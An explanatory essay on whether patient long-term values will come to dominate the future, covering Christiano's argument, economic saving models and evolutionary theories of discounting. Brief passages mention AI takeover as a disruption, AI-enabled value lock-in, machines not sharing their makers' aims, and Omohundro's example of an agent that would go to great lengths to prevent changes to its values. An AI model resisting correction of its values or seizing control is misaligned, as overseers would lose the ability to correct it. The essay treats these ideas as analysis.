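# Why long-term values may dominate the future, and what that implies for near-term strategy

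## The argument that patient values will govern the long run

Long-term values are preferences about what the world is like in the distant future, rather than about one's own life or the next few decades. Someone who saves for a comfortable retirement acts on a near-term preference, while someone who wants a flourishing civilisation to exist ten thousand years from now has a long-term one. Most people hold some mixture of the two. Economics, evolutionary theory and moral philosophy are all relevant to whether long-term values will gain influence, and the answer affects what people who care about the distant future should do today.

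Paul Christiano, a computer scientist later known for his research on AI safety, argued that patient values will become more influential over time in *Why might the future be good?* (2013), a post on his blog Rational Altruist. He reasoned that people who care about the far future have a motive to gather influence and keep it, so over many generations their preferences should displace those of people who care mainly about themselves or the present. He also thought that most people's wishes for the far future are fairly decent. If he is right about both, civilisation is already heading for a good future, and the main task is preventing anything from diverting it.

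It matters a good deal whether he is right. Crawford (2024) points out in *Should we expect the future to be good?* that people who expect a good future have more reason to work on survival, for instance by reducing extinction risk, while those who do not have more reason to work on preventing suffering on an astronomical scale.

### Patience, selection and influence

Patience, in this debate, means giving later outcomes nearly as much weight as earlier ones. Economists call this having a low discount rate, which is the rate at which an agent's concern for an outcome falls with each year of delay. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an outcome a century away carries about 5% of the weight it would carry today, compared with about 37% at a rate of 1%. Over a thousand years, even a 1% rate reduces the weight to roughly one part in 20,000. Anyone who cares much about the year 3000 must therefore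 have a discount rate very close to zero.

Patience differs from altruism. Altruistic values give impartial weight to the good of others, whoever they are and whenever they live. A ruler who wants his family to be in power five centuries from now is patient without being altruistic, and so is a zealot who wants the same for his creed.

Selection is any process, biological, cultural or economic, in which some types gain influence because of their traits. The argument is about the influence share of a set of values, which is the fraction of all resources and power that goes into serving those values. Crawford treats a group's influence as the number of its members times their average influence, so a small group can hold a large share if its members are rich or well placed.

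### Two pictures of a good future

*Why might the future be good?* opens with two stories that Christiano often heard. In the first, the decision-makers have lives that matter morally and want the best for themselves, and by bargaining they create a world that is good to live in, without anyone having to aim at the good of the whole. In the second, some future people have altruistic values and use whatever influence they have to make the world good.

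People who believe the bargaining story will want effective governments, efficient markets and good management of externalities (the effects of transactions on outsiders). Those who put more faith in altruists will want to change what future people value and to strengthen those who already share the right values. Christiano complained that disagreements about practical priorities often came down to this choice of story, and that hardly anyone discussed it seriously. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, also takes up the question. It asks whether people might steer towards a very good future even if only a small share of possible futures are that good.

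In Christiano's view, which story matters more depends on how common altruism will be and how much more value an altruist creates than a self-interested person with the same resources. He called his treatment of the second question "mostly vague hand-waving", but he thought altruistic preferences would account for most of the value in the future even if they controlled only 1% of the resources.

His reasons depend on his ethics. He holds that a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good, but self-interested people have little reason to create as many new people as they could. Self-interest also doesn't ensure that each new generation will enjoy life. He imagines a future in which almost all resources support automation that experiences nothing, or minds that crave survival but feel no joy. A self-interested mind without joy would have no particular reason to make itself happy.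 He grants that the analysis may fail for readers who think that productive people are, more or less by a law of nature, morally valuable.

If altruists matter that much, the next thing to ask is how much influence they will have.

### Why selection might favour patience

Christiano set out to refute the view that civilisation is sliding towards cutthroat competition, with selection gradually removing empathy. He first denies that evolution favours self-interest as such. Suppose that one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and a rival wants to fill it with copies of itself. The benevolent agent will first survive, gather resources and defend itself, or join with others to stop its rival's expansion, and will spend its share on happy people only later. During the competition the two behave alike, so the selfish goal brings no advantage.

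If every agent planned equally far ahead, each set of values would roughly keep its initial share of influence. But agents who care mostly about the present use their influence now, while those who care about later times invest or save it. This leads to Christiano's central claim that "What natural selection selects for is patience." If selection is efficient, he expects the greatest influence in a thousand years to belong to those who care today about what happens then (presumably he means whoever carries on their aims). Preferences about what happens to oneself should eventually disappear.

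He says that last prediction holds only for a narrow conception of personal identity. If someone counts distant descendants or copies as himself, his wish to survive is a long-term value, and selection would not tend to remove it.

His illustrations take a sentence each, without a model or data:

- In finance, more patient investors make higher returns and eventually accumulate much of the wealth.
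- In demography, people who care more about the future may have more children as a way to influence it, and so make up a larger part of later generations.
- In government, people who care what the state looks like in a hundred years will use their political influence to shape that, while others use theirs to win victories today.

The financial case is the most persuasive of these. An investor who does not spend a sum this year still has it next year, plus a return, and small differences in growth compound. If one fortune grows by 1% a year relative to another, the ratio between them rises by a factor of about 2.7 in a century and about 20,000 in a thousand years. Political influence is much harder to save. A party that stays out of today's disputes for the sake of the next century may not exist by then. Large families spread their parents' patience only if the children inherit it, which is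 far from certain.

Christiano nonetheless called the dynamic "one of the most solid features of an uncertain future". He acknowledged that some things can frustrate selection and efficient markets, and that he would not be too surprised if they kept doing so indefinitely. Confiscating old fortunes would be one example.

### Why history has not yet shown the effect

Life has been under selection for billions of years, yet the world is not full of patient agents. Christiano gave two reasons for this.

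One is short-range planning. He uses "consequentialist" to mean an agent that starts from an outcome it wants and reasons backwards to the actions that would bring it about. Animals, including humans, do this only locally, with little concern for consequences that are distant in time or space. Their larger goals emerge from a mix of drives and habits, and the drives that spread were the ones that led animals to multiply and gather resources without foresight. He sees something similar in organisations. Those that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while those that value something else find it hard to expand merely as a means without compromising their values.

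The other reason is value drift, the unintended change in the values of a person, institution or lineage over time. Parents cannot choose their children's values. Even parents who prize diversity and freedom of choice would want their children to prize at least those, but human reproduction makes what Christiano calls "very lossy copies", and each generation arrives with a fresh set of values. Institutions drift too. A founder who wants a charitable foundation to last for generations has to let it hire staff, who gradually pull it back towards the values of the general pool of employees. Selection can act only on traits that pass reliably from one generation to the next, so if patience does not, patient people may do well in every generation without their success accumulating.

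Machine intelligence could change both conditions. If the makers of the next generation could choose its characteristics and values directly, selection could act on those values. Christiano thought this was perhaps the most fundamental change that machine intelligence would bring. A capable planner would also have a motive to protect its values. Reducing Suffering's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* quotes an example from Omohundro (2008), in which an arsonist alters a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. The agent would go to great lengths to prevent this change because the outcome is terrible by its current values.

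These explanations are plausible, but they leave the argument with little historical support. If neither far-sighted planners nor faithful copies have existed so far, selection for patience cannot yet have operated at full strength, so its absence from the historical record does not count heavily against the theory. The argument is therefore a forecast about how selection will work under conditions that have never held.

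### The duration claim and the selection claim

People who discuss the far future often conflate two claims. The duration claim is that nearly all the value at stake lies in the long run, so the total depends on which values govern that period. The selection claim is about which values those will be.

The duration claim rests on simple arithmetic. If a civilisation lasts *T* years and every year is equally valuable, its first *n* years hold the fraction *n*/*T* of the total value. In a billion-year future, the first thousand years hold a millionth. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* generalises this to futures whose value varies, by treating the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve, and the value of changing course is the area between the old curve and the new one. In the billion-year example, raising the value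 of every later year by 1% is worth about ten thousand times as much as the first thousand years combined.

In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead defends the claim in his title. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) argues that the expected number of future sentient beings is vast, and that a society's best options for spending its resources do much more good in the far future than in the near future. Both arguments assume that the person valuing the future does not discount it. At a discount rate of 1% a year, all but about one part in 20,000 of the value of a billion-year future would lie in its first thousand years.

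The duration claim combines an ethical judgement with an assumption about how long civilisation will last, while the selection claim is a prediction about who will hold power. Either could be true without the other, since short-sighted people might govern for a billion years, or patient people might inherit a civilisation that soon dies out. Even if the far future matters most, it does not follow that people who care about it will control it.

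The two claims are stronger together, though, because selection can then be slow. If patient values took ten thousand years to prevail, impatient ones would still have governed only a hundred-thousandth of a billion-year future. The danger is that something else determines which values prevail before selection finishes. One way this could happen is lock-in, where some set of values or institutions stays fixed for a very long time. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that advanced AI could make lock-in feasible for millions of years or more.

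The duration claim also does not show that anyone alive today can affect the result, since most effects of present actions may wash out. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* sets three conditions for an effect to escape this objection. The effect must be path-dependent, meaning that it could easily not have happened if history had gone differently. It must also last about as long as extinction would, and it must change the expected value of the future in a predictable direction.

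### From the premises to a strategy

With the duration claim in the background, the argument runs as follows:

1. People who care about the far future gain influence relative to people who do not, so long-term values will govern most of the long run.
2. The long-term values that people hold are tolerably good.
3. So the future will probably be good, if nothing interrupts the process.
4. So protecting the continuity of the process deserves more effort than persuading people to become altruists.

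Crawford observes that Christiano mostly writes of altruists and egoists, and that the opening premise would be much less plausible if it were about altruists. Selection for patience also favors people devoted to a family dynasty or a fanatical cause, so the argument supports a forecast of a good future only if long-term values are tolerably good. Christiano roughly guesses that humanity's long-term interests, taken together, are perhaps ten times worse than his own values and probably not a thousand times worse, and he says that he drew his impressions mostly from academics and intellectuals.

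Crawford also points out that the step to a good future tacitly assumes that people with good values and most of the influence will succeed in what they attempt. They might fail because they misjudge what they would want on reflection, or because they build machines that do not share their aims.

The strategic conclusion depends on the possibility of disruption, meaning an event that ends or redirects the gradual course of civilisation, such as extinction, conquest or a takeover by AI with other values. If selection will raise the influence of altruistic values anyway, persuasion mostly makes that happen sooner, whereas a disruption could prevent it altogether. For this reason, Christiano does not make spreading altruism his first concern, even though he believes that altruists will create most of the value in the future. He says that if he thought altruism was unlikely to win out, he would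 be concerned with changing that.

Two of his later posts from the same year fit this reasoning. In June, *Against moral advocacy* (Christiano 2013) discussed attempts to change society's long-term values, for instance by making people care more about animals, God, or their ancestors. Christiano thought lasting success was far-fetched, and not particularly desirable even if possible. In October he wrote *Influencing the Far Future* for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, surveying changes that could last for millions of years. These included extinction and changes in a civilisation's values, so he did not think that changes in values always fade. He considered merely speeding up events essentially neutral, because it moves everything forward in time and barely alters the value of the whole. He also mentioned "speed bumps" such as war, long technological stagnation and social collapse,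 which might have no direct long-term effect but could make a larger catastrophe more likely later.

Although Christiano preferred continuity, he still thought it worthwhile to spread altruism faster, chiefly because this seemed a good way to make disruption less likely. He did not explain how, but presumably a society with more people who care about the future would be more careful about the risks to it. On this view, how much persuasion to do depends mainly on how well it protects continuity.

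### The assumptions that a reader found missing

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Why might the future be good?* objected that Christiano's forecast relied on unstated assumptions. Humans would have to build far-sighted systems whose values don't drift, and do so soon, before much further evolution. They would have to give those systems the altruistic values that people still hold at that point. And the systems would have to outcompete rivals that plan badly and whose values drift, or at least survive among them into the far future.

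Christiano had argued that values about the long term will dominate in the long term, and had suggested that present long-term values are mostly altruistic. He agreed that he had not addressed how values could change in important ways in the shorter term, particularly during a transition to machine intelligence. He thought people would probably handle the transition well, with a probability above 50% but below 90%, because everyone wants the same outcome and nobody could yet see the obstacles clearly enough to be confident that they were too hard.

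He resisted the point about competition. He thought a competitor that cannot reason about the future would be weak in the long run, and could win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else.

The commenter was not satisfied, because many researchers working towards human-level AI seemed to prefer "heuristic soup" designs, systems assembled from many rules of thumb with no single stable goal. This preference cast doubt on the idea that everyone wants the same outcome. The commenter also worried that the kind of planner with stable values that humans could build in time might be too inefficient to survive against other designs, even if it could survive as a singleton (a sole power without rivals).

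This objection is harder to answer than the one about short-sightedness. A rival might plan less well and still grow faster during the decades that matter, and Christiano had already granted that an irreversible victory would defeat his argument. The transition to machine intelligence is also supposed to make values copy faithfully, so the forecast depends on the transition both happening and going well. If he gave it less than a 90% chance of going well, he could not consistently be 90% confident that this route leads to a good future.

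## Economic models of patient and impatient savers

Christiano's financial example, in which patient investors end up with much of the wealth, is a version of an old idea in economics. Economists have since built formal models of that idea, which can be used to estimate how long the process takes and identify the conditions it depends on.

### Ramsey's conjecture and Becker's proof

The Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey stated the idea at the end of *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). He imagined families that live forever and discount their future well-being at constant rates that differ from family to family. He also assumed that a finite income was enough for the greatest conceivable well-being, which he called bliss, and that nobody could survive below some minimum income.

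In equilibrium, a family whose discount rate is below the interest rate must have reached bliss, because otherwise it would still be raising its spending. A family whose discount rate is above the interest rate must have fallen to the minimum. Ramsey concluded that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level." This division describes only the end point, and for a simpler economy, in which everyone discounts at the same rate, he warned that "it may be centuries before equilibrium is reached."

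Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved the conjecture for an economy that has already settled into a steady state. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, set out the assumptions of this kind of model:

- The economy has a fixed number of households, and they live for ever.
- Each household has a constant discount rate, and one household has a lower rate than all the others.
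- Every household supplies the same amount of labour and correctly foresees all future wages and interest rates.
- Firms make a single good from capital and labour, and each extra unit of capital adds less to output than the one before.
- Nobody can borrow.

The model also leaves out taxes and theft. In its steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages. This happens because the patient household keeps saving as long as the return on capital is higher than its discount rate. Its saving adds to the capital stock, which lowers the return. If it discounts the future at 1% a year, the return (after depreciation) ends up at 1%. Households that discount at 3% would rather spend their savings than earn 1% on them, so they eventually have none left.

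Becker's proof does not show that an economy starting away from the steady state will reach it. In models where time passes in discrete steps, theorists have found economies that cycle or behave chaotically, and Mitra and Sorger cite one in which even the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. They proved that in Ramsey's own formulation, where time is continuous, the most patient household owns all the capital from some finite date onwards. The counterexamples therefore probably result from dividing time into discrete steps.

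A bigger limitation for Christiano's purposes is that the other households keep their wages. In the post *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put capital's historical share of income in developed countries at 20% to 40%. At that share, a household that owned all of a country's capital would still receive less than half of the country's income, and the impatient households would spend the rest.

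### How long the patient take to catch up

The simplest version of the model leaves out wages. Suppose that two agents live for ever on their wealth and earn the same return *r*. Both have logarithmic utility, which means that a 1% rise in spending is worth the same to them whether they are rich or poor. Each agent has its own discount rate *ρ*. The result then takes four steps:

1. An agent that spends *c* a year gets a benefit of 1/*c* from spending one extra pound. If it saves the pound for a year, the pound grows by *r*, but the benefit of spending it counts for less by *ρ*. On the best plan the agent cannot gain by moving spending earlier or later, so *c* must grow at the rate *r* − *ρ*.
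2. The present value of the plan must equal the agent's wealth *W*. After discounting at the return *r*, the planned spending shrinks at the rate *ρ*, so its present value is *c*/*ρ*. This gives *c* = *ρW*, and the agent spends a fixed fraction of its wealth each year, equal to its discount rate.
3. The agent's wealth therefore grows at the rate *r* − *ρ*.
4. For a patient agent A and an impatient agent B, the logarithm of *W*<sub>A</sub>/*W*<sub>B</sub> changes at the rate (*r* − *ρ*<sub>A</sub>) − (*r* − *ρ*<sub>B</sub>) = *ρ*<sub>B</sub> − *ρ*<sub>A</sub>. The return has dropped out.

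In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) use the same rule for traders who act once per period. Each trader consumes a fixed fraction of wealth and invests the rest, and the fraction depends only on the trader's patience.

Suppose A has a discount rate of 1%, B has a discount rate of 3%, and A starts with 1% of all wealth. B is then 99 times as rich as A, and the two fortunes become equal after ln(99)/0.02 years, or about 230 years. After another 230 years, A owns 99%. B can keep getting richer forever even as its share of total wealth shrinks towards zero. If the return is 5%, for example, A's fortune grows at 4% a year and B's at 2%.

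A's spending catches up with B's later than its wealth does. When their wealth is equal, A spends 1% of its wealth a year and B spends 3%, so A accounts for a quarter of total spending. Their spending becomes equal about 285 years from the start.

Other starting points and other gaps between the discount rates give very different answers:

| Patient agent's share of wealth at the start | Years to equal wealth, gap of 2 percentage points | Gap of 0.5 points | Gap of 0.1 points |
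|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 110 | 440 | 2,200 |
| 1% | 230 | 920 | 4,600 |
| One millionth | 690 | 2,800 | 13,800 |

The starting share of wealth matters less than one might expect, because only its logarithm enters the calculation, but the gap in discount rates matters a great deal. To overtake the rest within the thousand years Christiano discussed, patient people who start with 1% of the wealth need a discount rate at least about half a percentage point lower than everyone else's.

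The rule also fails for a perfectly patient agent, because an agent with a discount rate of zero would spend nothing in any year. It would eventually own nearly everything but never use its wealth for the purpose it was saving for.

### False beliefs and attitudes to risk

Real investors also differ in how well they understand the world. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) proved that discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives in economies with complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible future event.

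Their later survey expresses this as a survival index for each trader, ln *β* − *I*, where *β* is the weight the trader gives to the next period relative to the present one, and *I* measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. If events have true probabilities *p* and the trader assigns them probabilities *q*, then *I* is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over all the events. A trader whose index is lower than someone else's eventually consumes almost nothing.

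A small error in beliefs can offset a large advantage in patience. Suppose traders bet once a year on a fair coin, and the patient agent from the example believes the probability of heads is 60%. This error lowers its index by about 0.0204, from −0.01 to −0.0304. The impatient agent knows the coin is fair and has an index of −0.03, so it wins, though extremely slowly.

This gives some reason to expect that patient owners who last will also understand the economy fairly well, but the pressure applies only to beliefs that affect how people invest. A dynasty can be wrong about history or the afterlife and lose nothing, as long as it saves and invests well. Even beliefs that affect investment only need to be more accurate than other traders' beliefs. If all traders are mistaken and equally patient, the one whose beliefs are closest to the truth ends up with the wealth.

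Selection among beliefs may also take a very long time. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) examines investors who are wrong about the economy's average growth rate. When everyone has the same preferences, those investors vanish in the long run, but the process is "excessively slow" in the paper's calibrations. If preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs are badly wrong can come to dominate the market. Such errors presumably cost investors much less than the error about the coin.

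The same paper's survival index includes risk aversion, but Blume and Easley's does not. Their result is for economies whose total resources stay within fixed bounds, and they note that it can fail if resources grow too fast. A standard formula from growth theory shows why. In this formula, *γ* is relative risk aversion, which also describes how quickly extra spending loses its value as spending rises (*γ* = 1 for logarithmic utility). Without uncertainty, an agent earning a return *r* wants its spending to grow at the rate (*r* − *ρ*)/*γ*, so in an economy that grows at the rate *g* it keeps up only if *r* is at least *ρ* + *γg*.

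In an economy that grows at 2% a year, an agent with a discount rate of 1% and a *γ* of 3 needs a return of 7% to save enough to keep pace with growth, because it expects to be richer later and so has less reason to save now. An agent with a discount rate of 3% and a *γ* of 1 needs only 5%. The second agent therefore saves more, despite its higher discount rate, and eventually owns almost all the wealth.

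An altruist who values happy people in proportion to their number, as Christiano does, has a *γ* close to zero, since the millionth happy person counts for as much as the first. Such a person would save readily even in a rich and growing economy, but would also be willing to take enormous gambles. Trammell and Patel discuss the Kelly rule, under which investors maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. If everyone saves at the same rate and can choose from the same investments, those who roughly follow the rule will almost certainly own nearly everything in the long run. An altruist who maximised expected wealth instead would take larger risks and very probably end up with a negligible share.

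These results no longer hold in incomplete markets, where people cannot insure against or bet on everything. Blume and Easley show that other features of people's preferences can then affect who survives, and that the market need not select for accurate beliefs.

### Borrowing limits, heirs and taxes

Becker's ban on borrowing makes the market incomplete. *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* explains that households in the standard model cannot borrow against their future wages, which stops the impatient from spending those wages early. Mitra and Sorger cite a 1982 result by Bewley for an economy without the ban, in which every household except the most patient consumes nothing after some finite time because it has sold its future wages to pay for earlier spending. Bankruptcy laws and the ban on slavery prevent people from selling all their future wages, which also limits how much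 the patient can own.

The least realistic assumption in these models is that families live for ever. Ramsey also considered people who care nothing for their heirs. They save when young and spend everything before they die, so wealth does not build up across generations and patient savers never come to dominate.

*Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* (Andolfatto and Redekop, 1998) models an economy in which people inherit wealth but not patience. In each period a fixed fraction of the population dies, and each heir receives the family's wealth and a randomly drawn discount factor. Patient people still tend to be richer, but their fortunes eventually pass to less patient heirs, who spend them. Wealth settles into a stable distribution in which many people own something.

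In the 230-year example, A's family would need about eight patient generations in a row, at 30 years per generation. If each heir has a one in ten chance of being patient, only one family in ten million will have seven patient heirs after a patient founder. Real children resemble their parents more than this assumes, so the true odds are better.

New arrivals can have a similar effect. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin study a growing population in which newcomers start with nothing and the existing owners do not plan for them. Depending on the conditions, either the most patient people still end up owning all the capital or less patient people permanently keep some of it.

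Taxation can stop this process. A tax that takes the same fraction of every fortune does not change the ratio between A and B, because it slows both equally. But if the tax costs A two percentage points more each year than B, A's share stops rising. Confiscation can have the same effect. Suppose governments seize 2% of slow-spending fortunes outright each year and leave ordinary ones alone. Patient owners' combined share of wealth then stops rising, and any single patient fortune has only about a 1% chance of lasting 230 years.

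### Patient philanthropy

Patient philanthropists try to apply this arithmetic to good causes by investing their money now, in the hope of doing more good with a larger sum later. A charitable fund also avoids one weakness of family wealth, which is that heirs may spend it quickly, because the fund's founder can write slow spending into its rules.

Trammell and Patel expect foundations and charitable trusts to receive a growing share of income once machines can do all work, especially those that commit to spending slowly. They think a fortune can last only with such a commitment, because a single generation of heirs can spend it all. People can already use complex family trusts to leave wealth to their descendants while preventing them from spending it quickly. Trammell and Patel think AI could make these commitments easier, since an AI system may be easier to bind to a policy than a human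 trustee.

Besides confiscation, a philanthropist has to worry about value drift. A fund whose trustees abandon its purpose is as useless to the founder as one the state has seized. These risks slow the growth of patient philanthropists' wealth both by making founders spend sooner and by removing some funds entirely. Suppose a founder does not discount the future at all, but each year the fund has a 1.5% chance of being lost to confiscation or drift. With logarithmic utility, the founder's best plan is to spend 1.5% of the fund a year, because money left for later may never serve the cause. Across many such funds, confiscation and drift take another 1.5% a year. The total equals the 3% that B spends, so the wealth of patient philanthropists as a group would grow no faster than B's. At a yearly risk of 1%, it would still grow one percentage point a year faster, and their share of the wealth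 could rise from 1% to half in about 460 years. Some endowments have lasted that long, but they may no longer serve their founders' aims.

Laws can also force a fund to spend quickly. According to Trammell and Patel, the United States generally requires foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. If a foundation spent 5% while someone like B spent only 3%, its size relative to B's fortune would halve every 35 years. But Trammell and Patel argue that foundations can largely get around the rule, and that it will hardly matter after full automation, when they expect interest rates many times higher than 5%.

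That second point depends on how other owners respond to high returns. With logarithmic utility, people spend the same fraction of their wealth whatever the return, so a 5% minimum would hold foundations back as much as before. But if *γ* is 2 and the return is 50%, someone with a discount rate of 3% spends over a quarter of their wealth each year. A foundation that spent 5% would then grow much faster than other owners' wealth.

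### Saving when machines do all the work

*Capital in the 22nd Century* takes its title from a 2013 book by the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation unless redistribution or shocks such as wars interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because machines have needed workers. When the rich accumulated more capital, the return on each machine fell and wages rose. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is not a close substitute for labour, at least in the American economy.

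Full automation would remove this correction. Full automation here means that machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. Additional capital then raises wages little relative to capital owners' income, and capital's share of income approaches 100%. The impatient households in Becker's model could still live on their wages forever, but those wages would be a vanishing share of total income, so the simple model without wages would describe the economy fairly well.

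The starting point would be very unequal. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. They think the coefficient for income could settle at around 0.95 even if everyone then had the same saving rate, return and tax rate. The highest recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. In *Uneven Growth* (2021), Moll, Rachel and Restrepo had already argued that automation increases inequality by raising the incomes of those who own capital.

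Differences among savers and investors would increase inequality further. Trammell and Patel expect the world's wealth to end up with those who start out richest, save the most, take roughly the right amount of risk, and can commit themselves and their heirs to continue. Patience is only one of these factors, and the others can outweigh it. Large investors have access to private companies and better advice. In the 230-year example, A's advantage disappears if B earns a return two percentage points higher than A's.

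Very high returns may also favour agents with a low *γ*, who still want additional resources once they are very rich, over agents with a low discount rate. At a return of 50%, the formula from growth theory implies that the resources of an agent with a discount rate of 1% and a *γ* of 2 grow by 24.5% a year, while those of an agent with a discount rate of 3% and a *γ* of 1 grow by 47%. At such returns, differences of a few percentage points in the discount rate hardly matter compared with differences in *γ*.

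Two replies appeared within weeks. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) discussed the claims that labour's share will fall to zero and that a global, progressive tax on capital is essentially the only remedy. He had trouble keeping track of the separate questions involved, such as how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who actually pays a tax. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that people who make economic arguments about AI often don't state their key assumptions, some of which are false or even absurd.

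A commenter on the original post doubted that human owners would keep their capital, because rapid change creates new kinds of capital and AI systems would know better than people which kinds to buy. The human share might then fall to roughly zero. The commenter also objected that economists treat preferences as fixed, although culture continually reshapes them. Both objections are serious for a forecast that covers centuries, because the models assume that the same agents, with the same preferences, still legally own their wealth at the end.

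Governments might also prevent patient savers from accumulating an ever larger share of wealth. Trammell and Patel consider taxes on capital and inheritance, and a minimum spending rate for individuals, which would work like a 100% tax on any saving above a certain level. They doubt that one country could tax capital heavily on its own, because investors would move their factories elsewhere. If governments did manage to cap inequality permanently, Trammell and Patel think the people with the most children, rather than the most patient savers, might dominate the future.

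### Patient owners need not be altruists

If property is secure and patience passes reliably to whoever controls the money next, these models support Christiano's forecast about wealth. Under those conditions, wealth should move towards patient owners, and a gap of a couple of percentage points between discount rates is enough for them to overtake everyone else within a few centuries.

The models do not predict what patient savers will want to do with their wealth, because the equations include a discount rate, beliefs, an attitude to risk and a return, but not the purpose of the spending. If altruists own a tenth of all patient wealth today, and they save and invest exactly as the other patient owners do, they will still own a tenth of it in a thousand years. Altruists may even accumulate less than equally patient people who save for their own descendants, because altruists also care about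 people who are suffering now and may spend money helping them immediately.

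## Evolutionary models of which values spread

Values spread through children, converts and imitation as well as through wealth. Researchers have modelled these routes with tools from evolutionary biology. Their models suggest why people today are fairly impatient, and how large and lasting an advantage patient people would need to take over.

### Why people discount the future

In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), the anthropologist Alan Rogers derived a discount rate from genetics. He assumed that human time preferences are in evolutionary equilibrium, so no mutation that changed them could spread. He then considered a mother who can use resources now or invest them for her daughter to use when she reaches her mother's present age. At that age, the daughter can expect as many further children as her mother can today. But the daughter has only a 50% chance of inheriting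 a gene that prompts the mother to invest, so investing helps the gene spread only if the resources more than double in value.

If a generation lasts *T* years and the population grows at the rate *p*, the mother breaks even at an interest rate *i* for which *e*<sup>*iT*</sup> = 2*e*<sup>*pT*</sup>. This gives

*i* = ln(2)/*T* + *p*.

Population growth raises the rate because one more descendant is a smaller fraction of a larger population. Rogers took *T* = 28.9 years from Taiwanese data for 1906, and set *p* to zero because the human population barely grew until the last few centuries. This gives a rate of about 2.4% a year, which he thought agreed reasonably well with actual long-term interest rates.

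Someone with these preferences would care very little about the distant future. Their concern halves with every generation, so after a thousand years, or about 35 generations, it falls to roughly one part in 26 billion.

The formula also fits Christiano's point about lossy copies. In its general form, the 2 becomes 1/*r*, where *r* is the fraction of genes the investor shares with the heir. An investor who could leave an exact copy would have an *r* of 1, and in a population of constant size this source of discounting would disappear.

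Even with ordinary children, the halving applies only to a benefit that goes to one child. In a population of constant size, people have two surviving children on average, who together carry as many copies of a parent's genes as the parent does, so a benefit that reaches every descendant, such as a drained marsh, need not lose value this way. Robson and Szentes (2014), in *A biological theory of social discounting*, modelled an economy in which individual selection shapes private saving and group selection shapes public saving. In the model's equilibrium, private capital earns at least two to three percentage points more than public capital. Evolution may therefore have left people more patient when they decide together than when they save for their own heirs.

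### Corrections to the 2% figure

Rogers's figure is less secure than its match with real interest rates suggests. In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (2008), a comment on Rogers's paper of the same name, Robson and Szentes pointed out that the delay depends on the mother's age when she gives birth. A 20-year-old who saves for her newborn daughter waits 20 years for the daughter to reach the age she is now, while a 30-year-old waits 30. By Rogers's formula, the first mother breaks even at 3.5% a year and the second at 2.3%, so a single market rate cannot match both.

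In Robson and Szentes's own worked example, parents save for their children, but the children use the money at a younger age than their parents are. Nobody makes the kind of transfer that Rogers's calculation depends on. Robson and Szentes also criticised his measure of a child's evolutionary value, because it treats all children as identical even though some inherit more and have better prospects. They agreed that a relatedness of one half affects how people trade the present against the future, but found that it does not imply any particular interest rate.

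Rogers also left out the risk that people die before a reward arrives. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2008) found that when people die independently of one another, evolution favours discounting at the population growth rate plus the death rate. Someone who delays having a child may die first, and other people's families keep growing in the meantime.

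This rule predicts far more patience than people show. Robson and Samuelson cite yearly death rates among hunter-gatherers of 1% at age ten and 4% at age sixty, and average population growth near zero over two million years. Measured discount rates are as high as 12% to 20%.

They think shared risks, such as droughts and epidemics, may explain the difference. Suppose that 2% of people die in an ordinary year, but once a century a disaster kills 90% of people at every age. For the population to stay stable over the long run, it must grow by about 2.3% a year between disasters. The disaster kills the same proportion of every family, so it does not change their relative sizes. But families that delay having children fall behind during the ordinary years, so the favoured discount rate is the 2.3% growth plus the 2% mortality, or 4.3%. If the same average number of deaths occurred independently,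 the rate would be only 2.9%. *Impatience and aggregate risk* gives an extreme example, in which the population doubles every year unless disaster strikes, and people should discount as if no disaster will occur.

Disasters on the scale of the first example would still explain only a small part of the gap. The models also disagree about how patience changes with age. For delays of five to ten years, Rogers predicted that young adults discount fastest, children slowest, and older adults at a rate in between. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* concludes instead that discount rates are probably U-shaped across age, with the lowest rates in the middle of life.

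These models do not show that selection works against long-run success. A child born earlier can have children of its own sooner, so genes that make people want children early may be the most common ten thousand years later. But such genes spread without any foresight, whereas Christiano's forecast requires agents that aim directly at distant outcomes and do better because of it.

### Hanson's prediction of longer views

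The economist Robin Hanson argues that competition will eventually produce such agents. In *Long Views Are Coming* (2018), he describes history as a contest between organisms, genes and cultures to control the distant future. Almost all the behaviour it has produced focuses on the short term, because long-range planning is hard.

Hanson thinks planning horizons have gradually lengthened. Predators and prey developed brains that could plan short stretches of a chase. Human foragers did not plan much further ahead, and it took a lot of cultural selection before farmers would plan for a whole year, storing grain for the winter and seed for the spring. Organisations today can carry out modest plans over a few years. If competition continues long enough, Hanson expects it to select for units that care about the distant future and can plan for it, and expects these units to dominate. He calls the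 date when this happens "Long View Day" and wants people to hasten it.

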